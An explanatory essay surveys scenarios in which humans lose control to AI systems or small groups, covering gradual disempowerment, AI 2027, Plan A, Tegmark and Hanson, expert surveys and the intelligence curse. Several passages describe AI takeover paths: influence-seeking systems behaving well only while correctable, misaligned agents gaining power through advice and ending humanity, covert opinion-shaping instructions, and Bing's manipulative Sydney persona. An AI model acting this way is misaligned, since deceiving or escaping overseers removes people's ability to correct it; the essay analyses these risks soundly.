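# If humans lose the dominant position: scenarios, and what people could do to protect their interests

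## What would it mean for humans to lose the dominant position?

Humans hold the dominant position on Earth in the sense that together they can decide how to use the world's resources and force. They choose which land grows wheat and which river gets a dam, and they command every army. Most individuals have a very small part in this, which they exercise through markets, governments and other institutions. Economists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have described futures in which this collective ability shrinks or passes to others, because AI systems do most of the work that humans do now, and those systems or the few people who own them make most of the decisions.

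Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the tasks humans can. A single system could prepare a household's tax return, teach a child algebra and, with a robot body, fix a leaking pipe. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, and a superintelligence would have a similar advantage in medicine, engineering and negotiation.

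Capital is everything productive other than human labour, together with the financial claims on it. A bakery's capital includes its oven, its premises, its ordering software and the shares in the company. If the bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and power, and $60 of that goes to wages, its labour share is 60%. A country's labour share is the part of national income that pays for work. Full automation means that machines can do every task in production (in a bakery, buying the flour, baking, selling the bread and repairing the oven), so no step has to wait for a person. A supermarket self-checkout isn't fully automated, because an attendant still has to come over when the scale jams. An economy could have AGI for some years before firms had built enough machines to reach full automation.

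The idea that machines might take over the dominant position is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler described it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he signed "Cellarius" and sent to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863. He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off than before. He saw one limit on the machines, which was that they depended on humans to build, feed and repair them. The British mathematician I. J. Good described how that dependence could end. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected that a good enough machine would design a better one, that people would then no longer need to work, and that the result would be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem. In *Speculations Concerning the First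 Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he added that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec described an economy in which robots would run industry, voters would tax it, and the proceeds would pay people a pension from an ever lower age. He called this the "long, comfortable retirement" of the human race.

### What the position rests on

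People influence large systems partly because those systems stop working without them. The tie Butler described between the machines and their keepers is one example. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish this implicit pressure from explicit acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. They suspect the implicit kind matters more, and think people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

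Work is the clearest example. According to figures used by Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of the income from US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) has gone to labour for over a century. An employer who needs staff has to offer terms they will accept, and staff can refuse to work for an industry they find harmful. Consumer power largely follows from this. Household purchases make up about 70% of the spending on US GDP, so firms mostly produce what people want to buy, but most consumers have money to spend because they, or someone in their household, can do useful work. A collapse in wages would therefore weaken both sources of influence, unless people had an income from elsewhere.

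Governments need people too, as taxpayers and as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of more responsive states to this reliance. Rentier states support the link, because they live on income from resources such as oil, depend little on taxing their citizens, and can act more independently of them. Soldiers and police can also refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government that gave it. Even totalitarian rulers need people to staff their security services. Judges and clerks have a less visible form of the same power when they use discretion in applying a rule.

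A vote counts only as long as officials, courts and, in the last resort, armed forces act on the result, whereas an employer who loses his staff or a general who loses his soldiers suffers at once. Moravec nevertheless put much of his trust in voting. He expected the vote to be "one of the very few advantages humans retain" in a robot economy, saw no motive for extending it to robots, and thought that voters' main job would be to protect their pensions. He was more optimistic than Kulveit and colleagues that the right to vote would survive once a government needed its voters for nothing else.

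### How much people lose, and to whom

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. Under absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even their basic needs. In terms of income, relative disempowerment means that most people's share of the economy's total income falls, and absolute disempowerment means that a person's yearly income no longer covers a year's necessities. If someone's income doubles while the economy grows tenfold, their share drops to a fifth of what it was, but they can buy twice as much if prices haven't changed.

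That proviso matters a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues describe one route from prosperity to poverty that works through *p*. AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even while total output rises, though entertainment might be almost free. In a second route, firms stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive, because serving machines pays better. Neither has happened, and how likely they are depends on how scarce land and energy would be in such an economy, and on who owned them.

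Power could pass to a small group of people who own the AI systems or command the state that runs them. Humans as a species would then still hold the dominant position in a narrow sense, but nearly everyone would have lost their part in it. Power could also pass to the AI systems themselves, through an AI takeover, in which they seize control against the will of humans, or through gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in many small steps that have the same effect without a coordinated seizure.

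Making AI systems obey their operators reduces the danger of an AI takeover, but it could also entrench a small ruling group. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, AI systems under effective control do not form independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, as human officials sometimes do. Rule by a small group could also turn into rule by AI, because owners who hand more and more decisions to systems too fast and complex for them to supervise may end up as figureheads.

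People can hand over decisions without losing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines meaningful agency as people's practical ability, through appropriate institutions, to shape consequential objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. A hospital that lets software assign its beds keeps this ability as long as its managers can overrule or replace the software. The paper sets a demanding standard for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, and evidence of severe harm or long disruption is not enough to show that they have. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could be effectively irreversible, but they rely on incentives and historical analogy because no society has yet gone through the process.

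Sienicki and Sienicki also place human agency on a notional scale from 0 to 1, but concede that the scale does not measure how influence is distributed among people. A high score could describe a world in which a few dozen people decide everything.

### What a person might want to protect

A person who worries about such a future may have any of several interests in mind. The most basic is subsistence: food, shelter and medical care. A very productive economy could provide these with a small part of its output, if whoever controlled the resources chose to. Physical safety is a separate interest, because a well-fed population can still face violence from a government, criminals or machines, and money buys protection only where someone enforces the law. Relative standing is a person's position compared with others, which affects things like who gets the house by the lake. Growth cannot raise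 everyone's standing, because one person can rise only if someone else falls. People may also want a say in decisions, which is roughly what Sienicki and Sienicki call meaningful agency. The last interest is useful activity, the wish to do something that other people need, which many people now satisfy through their jobs.

Oil-rich states can seem encouraging or worrying, depending on which human interests are considered. Moravec found Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates encouraging. Their oil revenue pays for foreign labour, which he compared to automation, and within a single generation they spread the new wealth broadly among their citizens through free health care, free education and undemanding government jobs. Kulveit and colleagues treat rentier states as a warning, because a government that does not tax its citizens gives them less reason to take part in politics and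 has less need of their consent. Both views can be right, since Moravec was mostly considering subsistence and comfort, while Kulveit and colleagues were considering people's say in decisions. Moravec's assessment also covered only citizens and left out the foreign workers, who hold the place of robots in his comparison.

Butler's domesticated humans would have food, care and even useful work tending the machines, but no say at all. Moravec's retired humans would keep their votes but lose their work. Moravec did not consider this much of a loss, because he thought a long prehistory of hunting and gathering had prepared people well for idleness. He expected those who went on working to do so mostly to amuse one another. Readers who think work matters more than he did will find little comfort in the pension, however generous.

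The same difficulty applies to practical advice. Savings might cover a person's basic needs without giving them any influence over events. A state pension could also cover those needs while making the person more dependent on the government that pays it.

### AI in late 2026

How soon all this becomes practical depends on what AI systems can do, and the evidence on that is uneven. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon", which is the time humans need for software tasks that a model completes with 50% success. On METR's original chart this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer and more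 open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) calculated that the tenfold step from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, objects that in real work inside OpenAI, at 80% success, task length grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. METR reviewed the company's internal data between 12 August and 29 October and estimated that by October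 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust.

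## What futures have been described?

Anyone who describes a world that runs mostly on machines has to say who makes the large decisions and what ordinary people live on once employers no longer need them. AI systems could make the decisions, or a few people could, or most people could through elections and other institutions. Ordinary people could live on returns on capital, transfers (money that a government collects and pays out), charity, or nothing at all. The two answers are less closely connected than one might expect. In some scenarios AI systems rule over people who live very well, including one in which everyone is rich but soon dies.

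### Futures in which AI systems decide

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described two ways in which people could lose control without anyone intending it. One arises because machine learning works best on measurable goals. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than actual crime, or to raise customer satisfaction scores than to improve customers' lives. As such systems take over more work, firms and governments hit the measured targets more reliably but lose the ability to pursue anything else. Christiano doubted that there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

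His other story is more abrupt. Training can reward a system for gaining influence, because influence helps with almost any task, and such a system has reason to behave well as long as people can still correct it. A war or a large cyberattack could then cause many systems to fail at once, and people could not regain control. Christiano said little about incomes, but they might rise for years while people lost control of events, since income is one of the easiest things to measure.

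*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes month by month how humans could lose control of AI, and has two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research while a Chinese rival follows a few months behind. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its developers tried to give it. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues anyway. Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, gains influence mostly by giving officials excellent advice. The American and Chinese systems later agree to be replaced by a joint system, in what both governments take for a peace settlement. People lose their jobs, but politicians who follow Agent-5's advice spend generously on them. By late 2029 most people draw a luxurious basic income, a regular payment without conditions, and ordinary people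 are more prosperous than ever. Humanity is extinct by 2030, according to *What you can do about AI 2027*, a later post by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. People could not have seen the danger in their own finances.

The physicist Max Tegmark set out twelve possible outcomes in *Life 3.0* (2017), and about half of them differ mainly in how a dominant AI treats people. His "benevolent dictator" runs society under strict rules and provides everyone with a pleasant life. His "protector god" intervenes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. A "zookeeper" keeps some humans alive much as a zoo keeps animals, and "conquerors" get rid of humans. Where people survive under a dominant AI, it provides for them because its goals happen to include doing so, and they could not enforce the arrangement if those goals changed.

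*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is harder to classify, because the machines in it are copies of people. An em is software that reproduces a particular human brain in enough detail to think and work as that person would. Once one em exists, anyone with a suitable computer can run another, so competition pushes an em's wage down to roughly the cost of its hardware and energy, which is too little for a human to live on. Hanson expected the em economy to double about every month and ems to make most of its decisions.

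Humans in Hanson's scenario retire, and their comfort depends on what they owned beforehand. They begin with nearly all of the world's capital, which grows along with the economy. If a retiree's shares kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, and she spent none of the proceeds, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Someone who began with no assets would need charity or transfers to avoid starving. Private savings make a larger difference here than in any of the other scenarios, but they protect people only if ems keep respecting the property of humans they no longer need.

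### Futures in which a few people decide

In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives up some of its lead and rebuilds its systems so that researchers can read their reasoning. The new systems appear to do what their operators want, although humans wrote little of the evidence for this and some of the company's researchers beg for more time. The President and a small Oversight Committee now have a superhuman adviser and decide who else may use it. In the 2028 election campaign, the committee gives both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might otherwise go to the press. The company also releases a smaller version to the public with secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI.

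Ordinary Americans in this ending still vote, and both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job, but voters have no say in some of the largest decisions. In July 2028 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate directly and divide the property rights to resources in space, with most going to the American side. The Chinese system, which is misaligned, would accept the overthrow of China's government in return for a few percent more of those resources. Citizens of both countries hear only about a peace treaty, and welcome it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

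In Tegmark's version of rule by a few people, the "enslaved god", humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth. The people in control decide whether the rest of humanity shares in that wealth. He also described a surveillance state, named after Orwell's *1984*, that permanently bans superintelligence research. People there would presumably still have jobs, since the ban stops the technology that would have replaced them, but they would have no say in government.

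### Futures in which most people keep a say

Two of Tegmark's outcomes have no ruler. In his "libertarian utopia", humans and machines live side by side and respect one another's property, so people live on what they own. In his "egalitarian utopia", nobody owns property and everyone receives a guaranteed income. Tegmark focused more on describing these end states than on how a society would reach them.

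The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) concentrates on the path to superintelligence. It begins in much the same world as the group's earlier scenario, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that the other side can inspect. *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive.

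That estimate is one reason for the length of the delay. Another is that treaties often don't last. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the American and Russian arms treaties that expired in 2026. The two governments therefore let AI advance at a controlled pace until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of the most gifted humans. Companies keep these systems in guarded data centres and have huge numbers of them work on making later systems safe.

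Life changes drastically during the pause. Rodriguez and Cox report that by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and output grows so fast that governments limit it to one doubling a year. People live on a "citizen's dividend", which pays $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. This 64-fold rise shouldn't be read as a forecast of ordinary purchasing power, because the amounts allow for a collapse in the price of most goods and the scenario ties the dividend to the production of compute (the computing power on which AI systems train and run). A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world output and the average person's real wealth both grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. On average, people would then keep their share of the economy as well as their standard of living, which would rule out relative disempowerment in income. But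 an average can hide large differences between people, and the outcome also depends on governments continuing to pay the dividend.

Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AI systems are safe, governments hand them what the scenario calls the "sovereignty layer". A president still makes day-to-day policy, but an AI system controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Humans thus choose to give up part of their dominant position. In an epilogue, superintelligent systems help human governments divide the resources of space, partly by auctioning galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to letting people sell their claims to these resources, because the buyers and their heirs could stay ahead forever. The claims would also be hard to enforce. If an aggressor seized a settled galaxy, its neighbours might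 not find out for millions of years, according to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026).

### Scenarios that stop around 2030

Governments and policy institutes usually look only a few years ahead. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes five futures built from six uncertainties: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, the effect on jobs, and cooperation between countries. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows, and AI outperforms humans at only a minority of mental tasks. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" both assume that AI progresses until it matches most humans at most mental tasks. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks and new roles appear, whereas in "Transformation Economy", firms remove people from most tasks and the profits go largely to companies outside Britain.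 In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks while governments neglect safety in order to compete.

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, describes five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor controls development or several share it. In "Plateau", AI companies run short of good training data in 2026 and investors lose interest. In one ending, cheap and modest AI tools spread through daily life, and in the other, criminals use freely available models for a wave of hacking. In "Big AI", a few companies sell capable AI agents that still need human supervision, and in one ending those companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.

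These scenarios are useful for planning a finance ministry's next few budgets, but they leave out most of what someone worried about permanently losing their livelihood would want to know. They end before anyone has lived for long without work. The Government Office for Science also assumes no response from the British government, so that officials can test their own policies against each future. This is sensible for that purpose, but it leaves unemployed people in "Transformation Economy" with no stated income beyond what present arrangements would give them. Neither set covers what would happen to property rights or elections if the state no longer needed workers, soldiers or taxpayers.

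The table compares the scenarios. Some entries are interpretations, particularly where an author described power in detail and hardly mentioned money.

| Scenario | Who decides | What ordinary people live on | Do law and property persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, *The Age of Em* | Mostly ems | Returns on capital; charity, transfers or nothing for those without any | Yes, and retired humans depend on it |
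| Tegmark, "libertarian utopia" | No single ruler | Returns on capital | Yes |
| Tegmark, "egalitarian utopia" | Most people | Transfers | Law does, property does not |
| Tegmark, "benevolent dictator" and "zookeeper" | An AI system | Charity | Only as far as the AI allows |
| Tegmark, "enslaved god" | Whoever controls the AI | Whatever the controllers choose to give | At the controllers' discretion |
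| Christiano, measurable goals | AI systems, increasingly | Not stated | In form, with less and less human control |
| Christiano, influence-seeking systems | AI systems, after a breakdown | Not stated | Probably not after the breakdown |
| *AI 2027*, "race" | AI systems | Transfers, until extinction | Until the takeover |
| *AI 2027*, "slowdown" | A president and a small committee | Transfers, which both parties promise | Yes, though AI systems negotiate property in space |
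| AI Futures Project, *Plan A* | Governments; from 2040 AI systems have the final say over force | Transfers, and later claims on space | Yes |
| Government Office for Science, "Transformation Economy" | Existing governments and mostly foreign firms | Wages for some; no new transfers | Yes, by assumption |
| CFG, "Big AI" | A few companies, more and more | Mostly wages | Yes, though governments may be unable to restrain the companies |

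People live mainly on their own capital only in Hanson's story and Tegmark's libertarian utopia. Transfers are much more common, and they appear under very different rulers, so a large payment from the state is weak evidence of who is in charge.

### What a scenario can show

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent. The race ending, for instance, describes an AI takeover that does not begin with an attack and in which poverty does not drive people to resist. Anyone who thinks such a takeover is impossible has to say which step fails. Scenarios can also expose a weakness in a policy. A government that planned to support unemployed workers by taxing the profits of domestic AI firms might have enough money in "Augmented Growth" but too little in "Transformation Economy", where most of the profits are abroad.

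Extra detail makes a scenario easier to picture but, if anything, less likely to come true exactly as written. If a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about a 35% chance. In a footnote to the 2025 scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors describe it as "something like our mode" and add that their median date for AGI is somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely outcome, but it can still be improbable, just as seven is the most likely total of two dice but comes up only one time in six.

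The Government Office for Science leaves the likelihood of each future out of its remit. Its staff argue that collecting data or calculating probabilities can resolve risk but not deep uncertainty. The argument has some merit, since nobody has a record of past transitions to AGI from which to work out frequencies. But a household still has to decide how much money and effort to put into preparing for each future, and any such decision implies a rough view of the odds.

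Readers can check the dated parts of a scenario as time passes. In CFG's "Plateau", progress has levelled off by late 2026, but the evidence so far points the other way, at least in software. The Government Office for Science reports that METR's time horizon for leading models rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Astral Codex Ten credits the 2025 scenario with foreseeing how quickly coding agents would spread in early 2026, although Alexander co-wrote the scenario and is not a neutral judge. Accuracy about a scenario's early steps is also weak evidence for its later ones, since programmers' use of coding agents doesn't show whether a superintelligence would kill people or whether a parliament would vote for a dividend.

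### Is *Plan A* too optimistic?

The AI Futures Project presents *Plan A* as a recommendation, not a prediction, but considers it plausible enough to aim for. One criticism is that its optimism is selective. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario has the United States make only good choices, while every other country behaves as one would expect, including by trying to thwart the Americans when it has reason to. *Plan A* therefore simply assumes that the American president is wise, but it explains China's agreement on the grounds that China is behind in the race and an enforced tie would suit it.

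Critics complain that readers can't tell which events the authors want and which they included only for realism. The 2040 handover could be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to sell. Someone who would prefer a much slower handover needs to know which. In the scenario, the science of making AI systems safe matures in 2038 and the handover follows two years later, which leaves ordinary voters very little time to understand the handover, let alone consent to it. Critics also argue that if the people most worried about AI publish a plan that packs centuries of progress into a few years, a slower course may come to look unrealistic.

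A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement raises a more practical problem: the story needs American leaders to accept by 2028 that superintelligence is close and that any response has to involve China. The reader doubts that politicians think this way, and also asks why the government in the story never takes over the AI companies, since voters dislike them and the law may already allow it. Astral Codex Ten concedes that political will is a difficulty. The project's answer is that AI forecasting tools will become trustworthy enough to convince voters and politicians of which policies work, but this hope depends on people trusting AI.

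In their postscript, the authors ask critics to compare the plan with real alternatives instead of a "hazy but pleasant fantasy", as the essay site Algorism reports. They put the chance that something like the plan happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the risk that it would end in total catastrophe anyway at roughly 15%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world follows the plan and escapes catastrophe. Kokotajlo expects that researchers won't solve the safety problems in time. One of the authors said of the epilogue, in the launch discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, that people should by then leave most such questions to the AI systems, and that the team described particular solutions to give readers something concrete.

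These replies make clear that the authors don't expect a happy outcome, but they are less clear about which parts of the plan are essential. For example, an employment rate of 8% may be a goal, a drawback the authors accept, or just a result of their economic model.

A related disagreement is about speed. Some critics expect control over AI to become about as important as control over the American or Chinese military within 10 to 20 years, which would be fast by historical standards but well short of a sudden jump to world domination. They point out that AI's test scores have risen far more quickly than its effects on daily life. Kokotajlo answers that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than his 2025 scenario predicted, and that these companies' own use of AI is an important effect. If the critics are right, voters would have more time to react, and domestic law might matter more than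 a treaty with China.

### What experts have estimated

Surveys are another way to estimate the odds. In the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or journals. They asked one group for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was about 16%. A second group was asked about the same outcome, but only if it was caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI systems, and gave a median of 10%. A third group was asked the first question about only the next 100 years, and its median was also 5%.

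The second result is a reason for caution. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more probable than the outcome from all causes. Different people answered the two versions, and mentioning a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. If a change of wording can double the median, the answers are rough impressions. Respondents also gave them before the AI systems of the last three years existed.

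People with a strong record in forecasting have been less worried, at least about extinction. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports the results of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median "superforecaster" gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Kokotajlo is far more worried. Rodriguez and Cox report that he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

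None of these figures covers every future in the table. A world in which a few people control obedient AI systems and everyone else lives on an allowance would arguably not count as disempowerment of "the human species". The tournament's extinction question leaves out every future in which people survive without power. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern various developments deserved, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% did so for AI making economic inequality worse. These answers measure researchers' concern about the two dangers, not the probability of either.

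## How could people lose influence without an AI takeover?

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked. A firm replaces its bookkeepers because software is cheaper. A ministry automates its permit office because applicants complain about the queue. Each decision makes sense to whoever takes it, and nobody chooses the total effect. The argument consists of six claims:

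1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate acts such as voting, and also because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over much of the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
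4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If they all drift together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the end perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The claim that economies and governments have served people fairly well is modest. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, defends it in a profile of the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The nonprofit concedes that these systems also produce wars and pollution, but points out that the human population has grown, become richer and come to live longer. It is harder to show that these good results depend on people being useful. Some may come from scientific knowledge, or from a widespread belief that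 people have rights, and both could outlast the need for workers.

Schools are a good example because they employ people, teach children what to value, and are usually a public service. Suppose a country's schools gradually replace their teachers with AI tutors, most of them supplied by one large company.

### The economy

A school today has to keep its teachers reasonably content. Teachers can leave if the head makes unreasonable demands, and if the ministry cuts their pay, their union can strike and close schools across the country.

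Schools would still be under strong pressure to replace teachers. Training a teacher takes years and produces one teacher, whereas a company can copy a good tutoring system for the price of the computing power. Schools that employ people must also follow rules on pay and safety and make social security contributions, and few comparable rules apply to software. If students expect AI tutors to replace teachers, fewer of them train to teach, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. The resulting shortage gives schools another reason to buy AI tutors.

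Earlier machines usually left people the more complex part of a job. A calculator did the arithmetic, but an engineer still had to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, think AI could do the more complex part too. In their simplified model, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

Authority tends to pass to whoever does the work. 80,000 Hours imagines a company board that goes against the advice of its AI systems and sees the share price plummet because the systems had the better strategy. A head teacher could likewise keep the formal right to change the tutors' lessons, but she would soon stop using it if every change lowered exam results and led parents to choose another school. The tutoring company would still have a reason to please whoever paid it, so parents and the ministry would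 keep some influence as long as they had money to spend, but teachers would have lost theirs.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to cover beliefs, habits, values, art and media, which they treat as competing to spread from person to person. Until now, all of these have needed human hosts, which has roughly limited how harmful they could become. A community that adopted a ruinous belief tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the belief disappeared with it. Plenty of harmful ideologies have still lasted for generations, but even the worst needed enough living followers to keep them going.

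AI systems could write the stories, choose who sees them, and discuss them with people. People would have good reasons to accept this. Few people have unlimited patience or affection, and software can imitate both cheaply at any hour. Once most of a person's friends use such systems, opting out also means missing much of the conversation. In the school example, the tutor never loses its temper and remembers that a particular boy likes volcanoes. Children may well prefer it to Mrs Jones, and may learn more from it. But the values they absorb now depend on how the company trained the tutor and which lessons keep pupils engaged, without teachers in between who have their own opinions.

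An episode from 2023 shows how AI output can influence later AI models. Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues consider the actual harm small. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper on culture and AI governance, treats the case as a pattern spread by the AI training loop rather than by humans. This is an overstatement, since people provoked Sydney, found it fascinating and passed it on.

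Sahoo's main argument is stronger. People notice when they can't find work or when their vote stops mattering, but culture shapes what they want. Someone whose tastes and values have shifted under the influence of AI will feel that she has changed her mind, and she won't feel any loss. If this is right, consumer boycotts and elections offer little protection, because they only work when people object. The claim is hard to test for the same reason. Contented people could be evidence of capture or evidence that nothing is wrong, and Sahoo gives no clear way to tell which. He also states that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election results, but he cites only a book chapter from 2014.

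People could lose influence over culture even while human art flourishes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, while their cultures remain marginal in the states that surround them. Human artists could similarly have little effect on a much larger machine culture around them.

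### The state

Governments built public schools partly out of self-interest. Kulveit and colleagues link mass education to states' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They think the same need helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and had an army made up largely of machines would have less reason to teach children to read.

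States have their own motives for automating. A country that relies on people for defence and economic planning may fall behind rivals that automate them. Software can process a benefit claim in seconds and doesn't take bribes. It also appeals to rulers who fear their own officials. In the school example, the ministry lets the company's software assign pupils to schools and draft the assignment rules. A mother who wants to appeal needs an AI system to read the thousands of pages of rules, and another AI system reviews her case.

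Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would campaign, win and take office, then ask their AI advisers what the law is, what it should be and how to write it. A government would have less to lose by ignoring its voters, since they would pay less tax and could not easily revolt against automated police. But this does not show that the government would want to ignore them. A politician who still has to win the next election has a strong reason to please parents, regardless of how much tax they pay. The argument therefore also has to explain how elections would lose their influence over politicians, and Kulveit and colleagues look for an explanation in how the three systems affect one another.

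### How one loss leads to the next

Suppose that ten years after the tutors arrive, many parents decide that the use of them has gone too far, perhaps because their children are lonely or all seem to hold the same opinions. The parents could once have joined forces with the teachers' union, but it has almost no members left. They can still turn to the government, but the tutoring company now earns what the teachers used to earn and can spend part of it on lobbyists and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues cite that industry as a case in which money shaped both policy and public attitudes. Many of the younger voters learned to read from a tutor and are fond of it. The ministry can't run a school without the company's software, and its economists warn that exam results would fall behind those of neighbouring countries.

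Repairing one loss can also deepen another. If the government pays every former teacher a generous allowance, they have an income, but they now depend for their rent on a government they once supported with their taxes and whose schools they could close by striking. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, the burden has shifted from the economy to the state, which has gained leverage over the people it supports. If parents instead ask the government to control what the tutors teach, they give it a powerful way to shape their children's political views.

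The company protects its profits, the ministry protects its results, and parents choose what seems best for their own child, so people could lose influence without anyone conspiring against them. Each causal link is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong the links are, and the argument as a whole could still be weak. They do quote a numerical forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that probability in the 2030s. 80,000 Hours says it is "very uncertain" about the odds.

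### The intelligence curse

The resource curse is the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse in the long run than countries without them. The economist Paul Krugman traces the term to Richard Auty in 1993 and calls the idea familiar but controversial. Drago and Laine (2025) apply it to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They start with the political side of the curse, in which oil makes rentier states independent of their citizens. They argue that if AGI produces most of the income, every powerful organisation, including companies, could gain the same independence.

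People could lose influence if governments and companies no longer profit from investing in them. Suppose that a government spends $100,000 on a child's education and health, and that she later pays $150,000 more in tax as a result (ignoring interest). Even a selfish government would make that investment. If AGI can do any job she might have trained for, the extra tax falls to nothing and the government doesn't get its money back. The same reasoning applies to a company that trains apprentices. Some governments will keep spending on children because they care about them or because voters insist, but no longer out of self-interest. The introduction to *The Intelligence Curse* concludes that states and companies "will no longer have an incentive to care about regular people".

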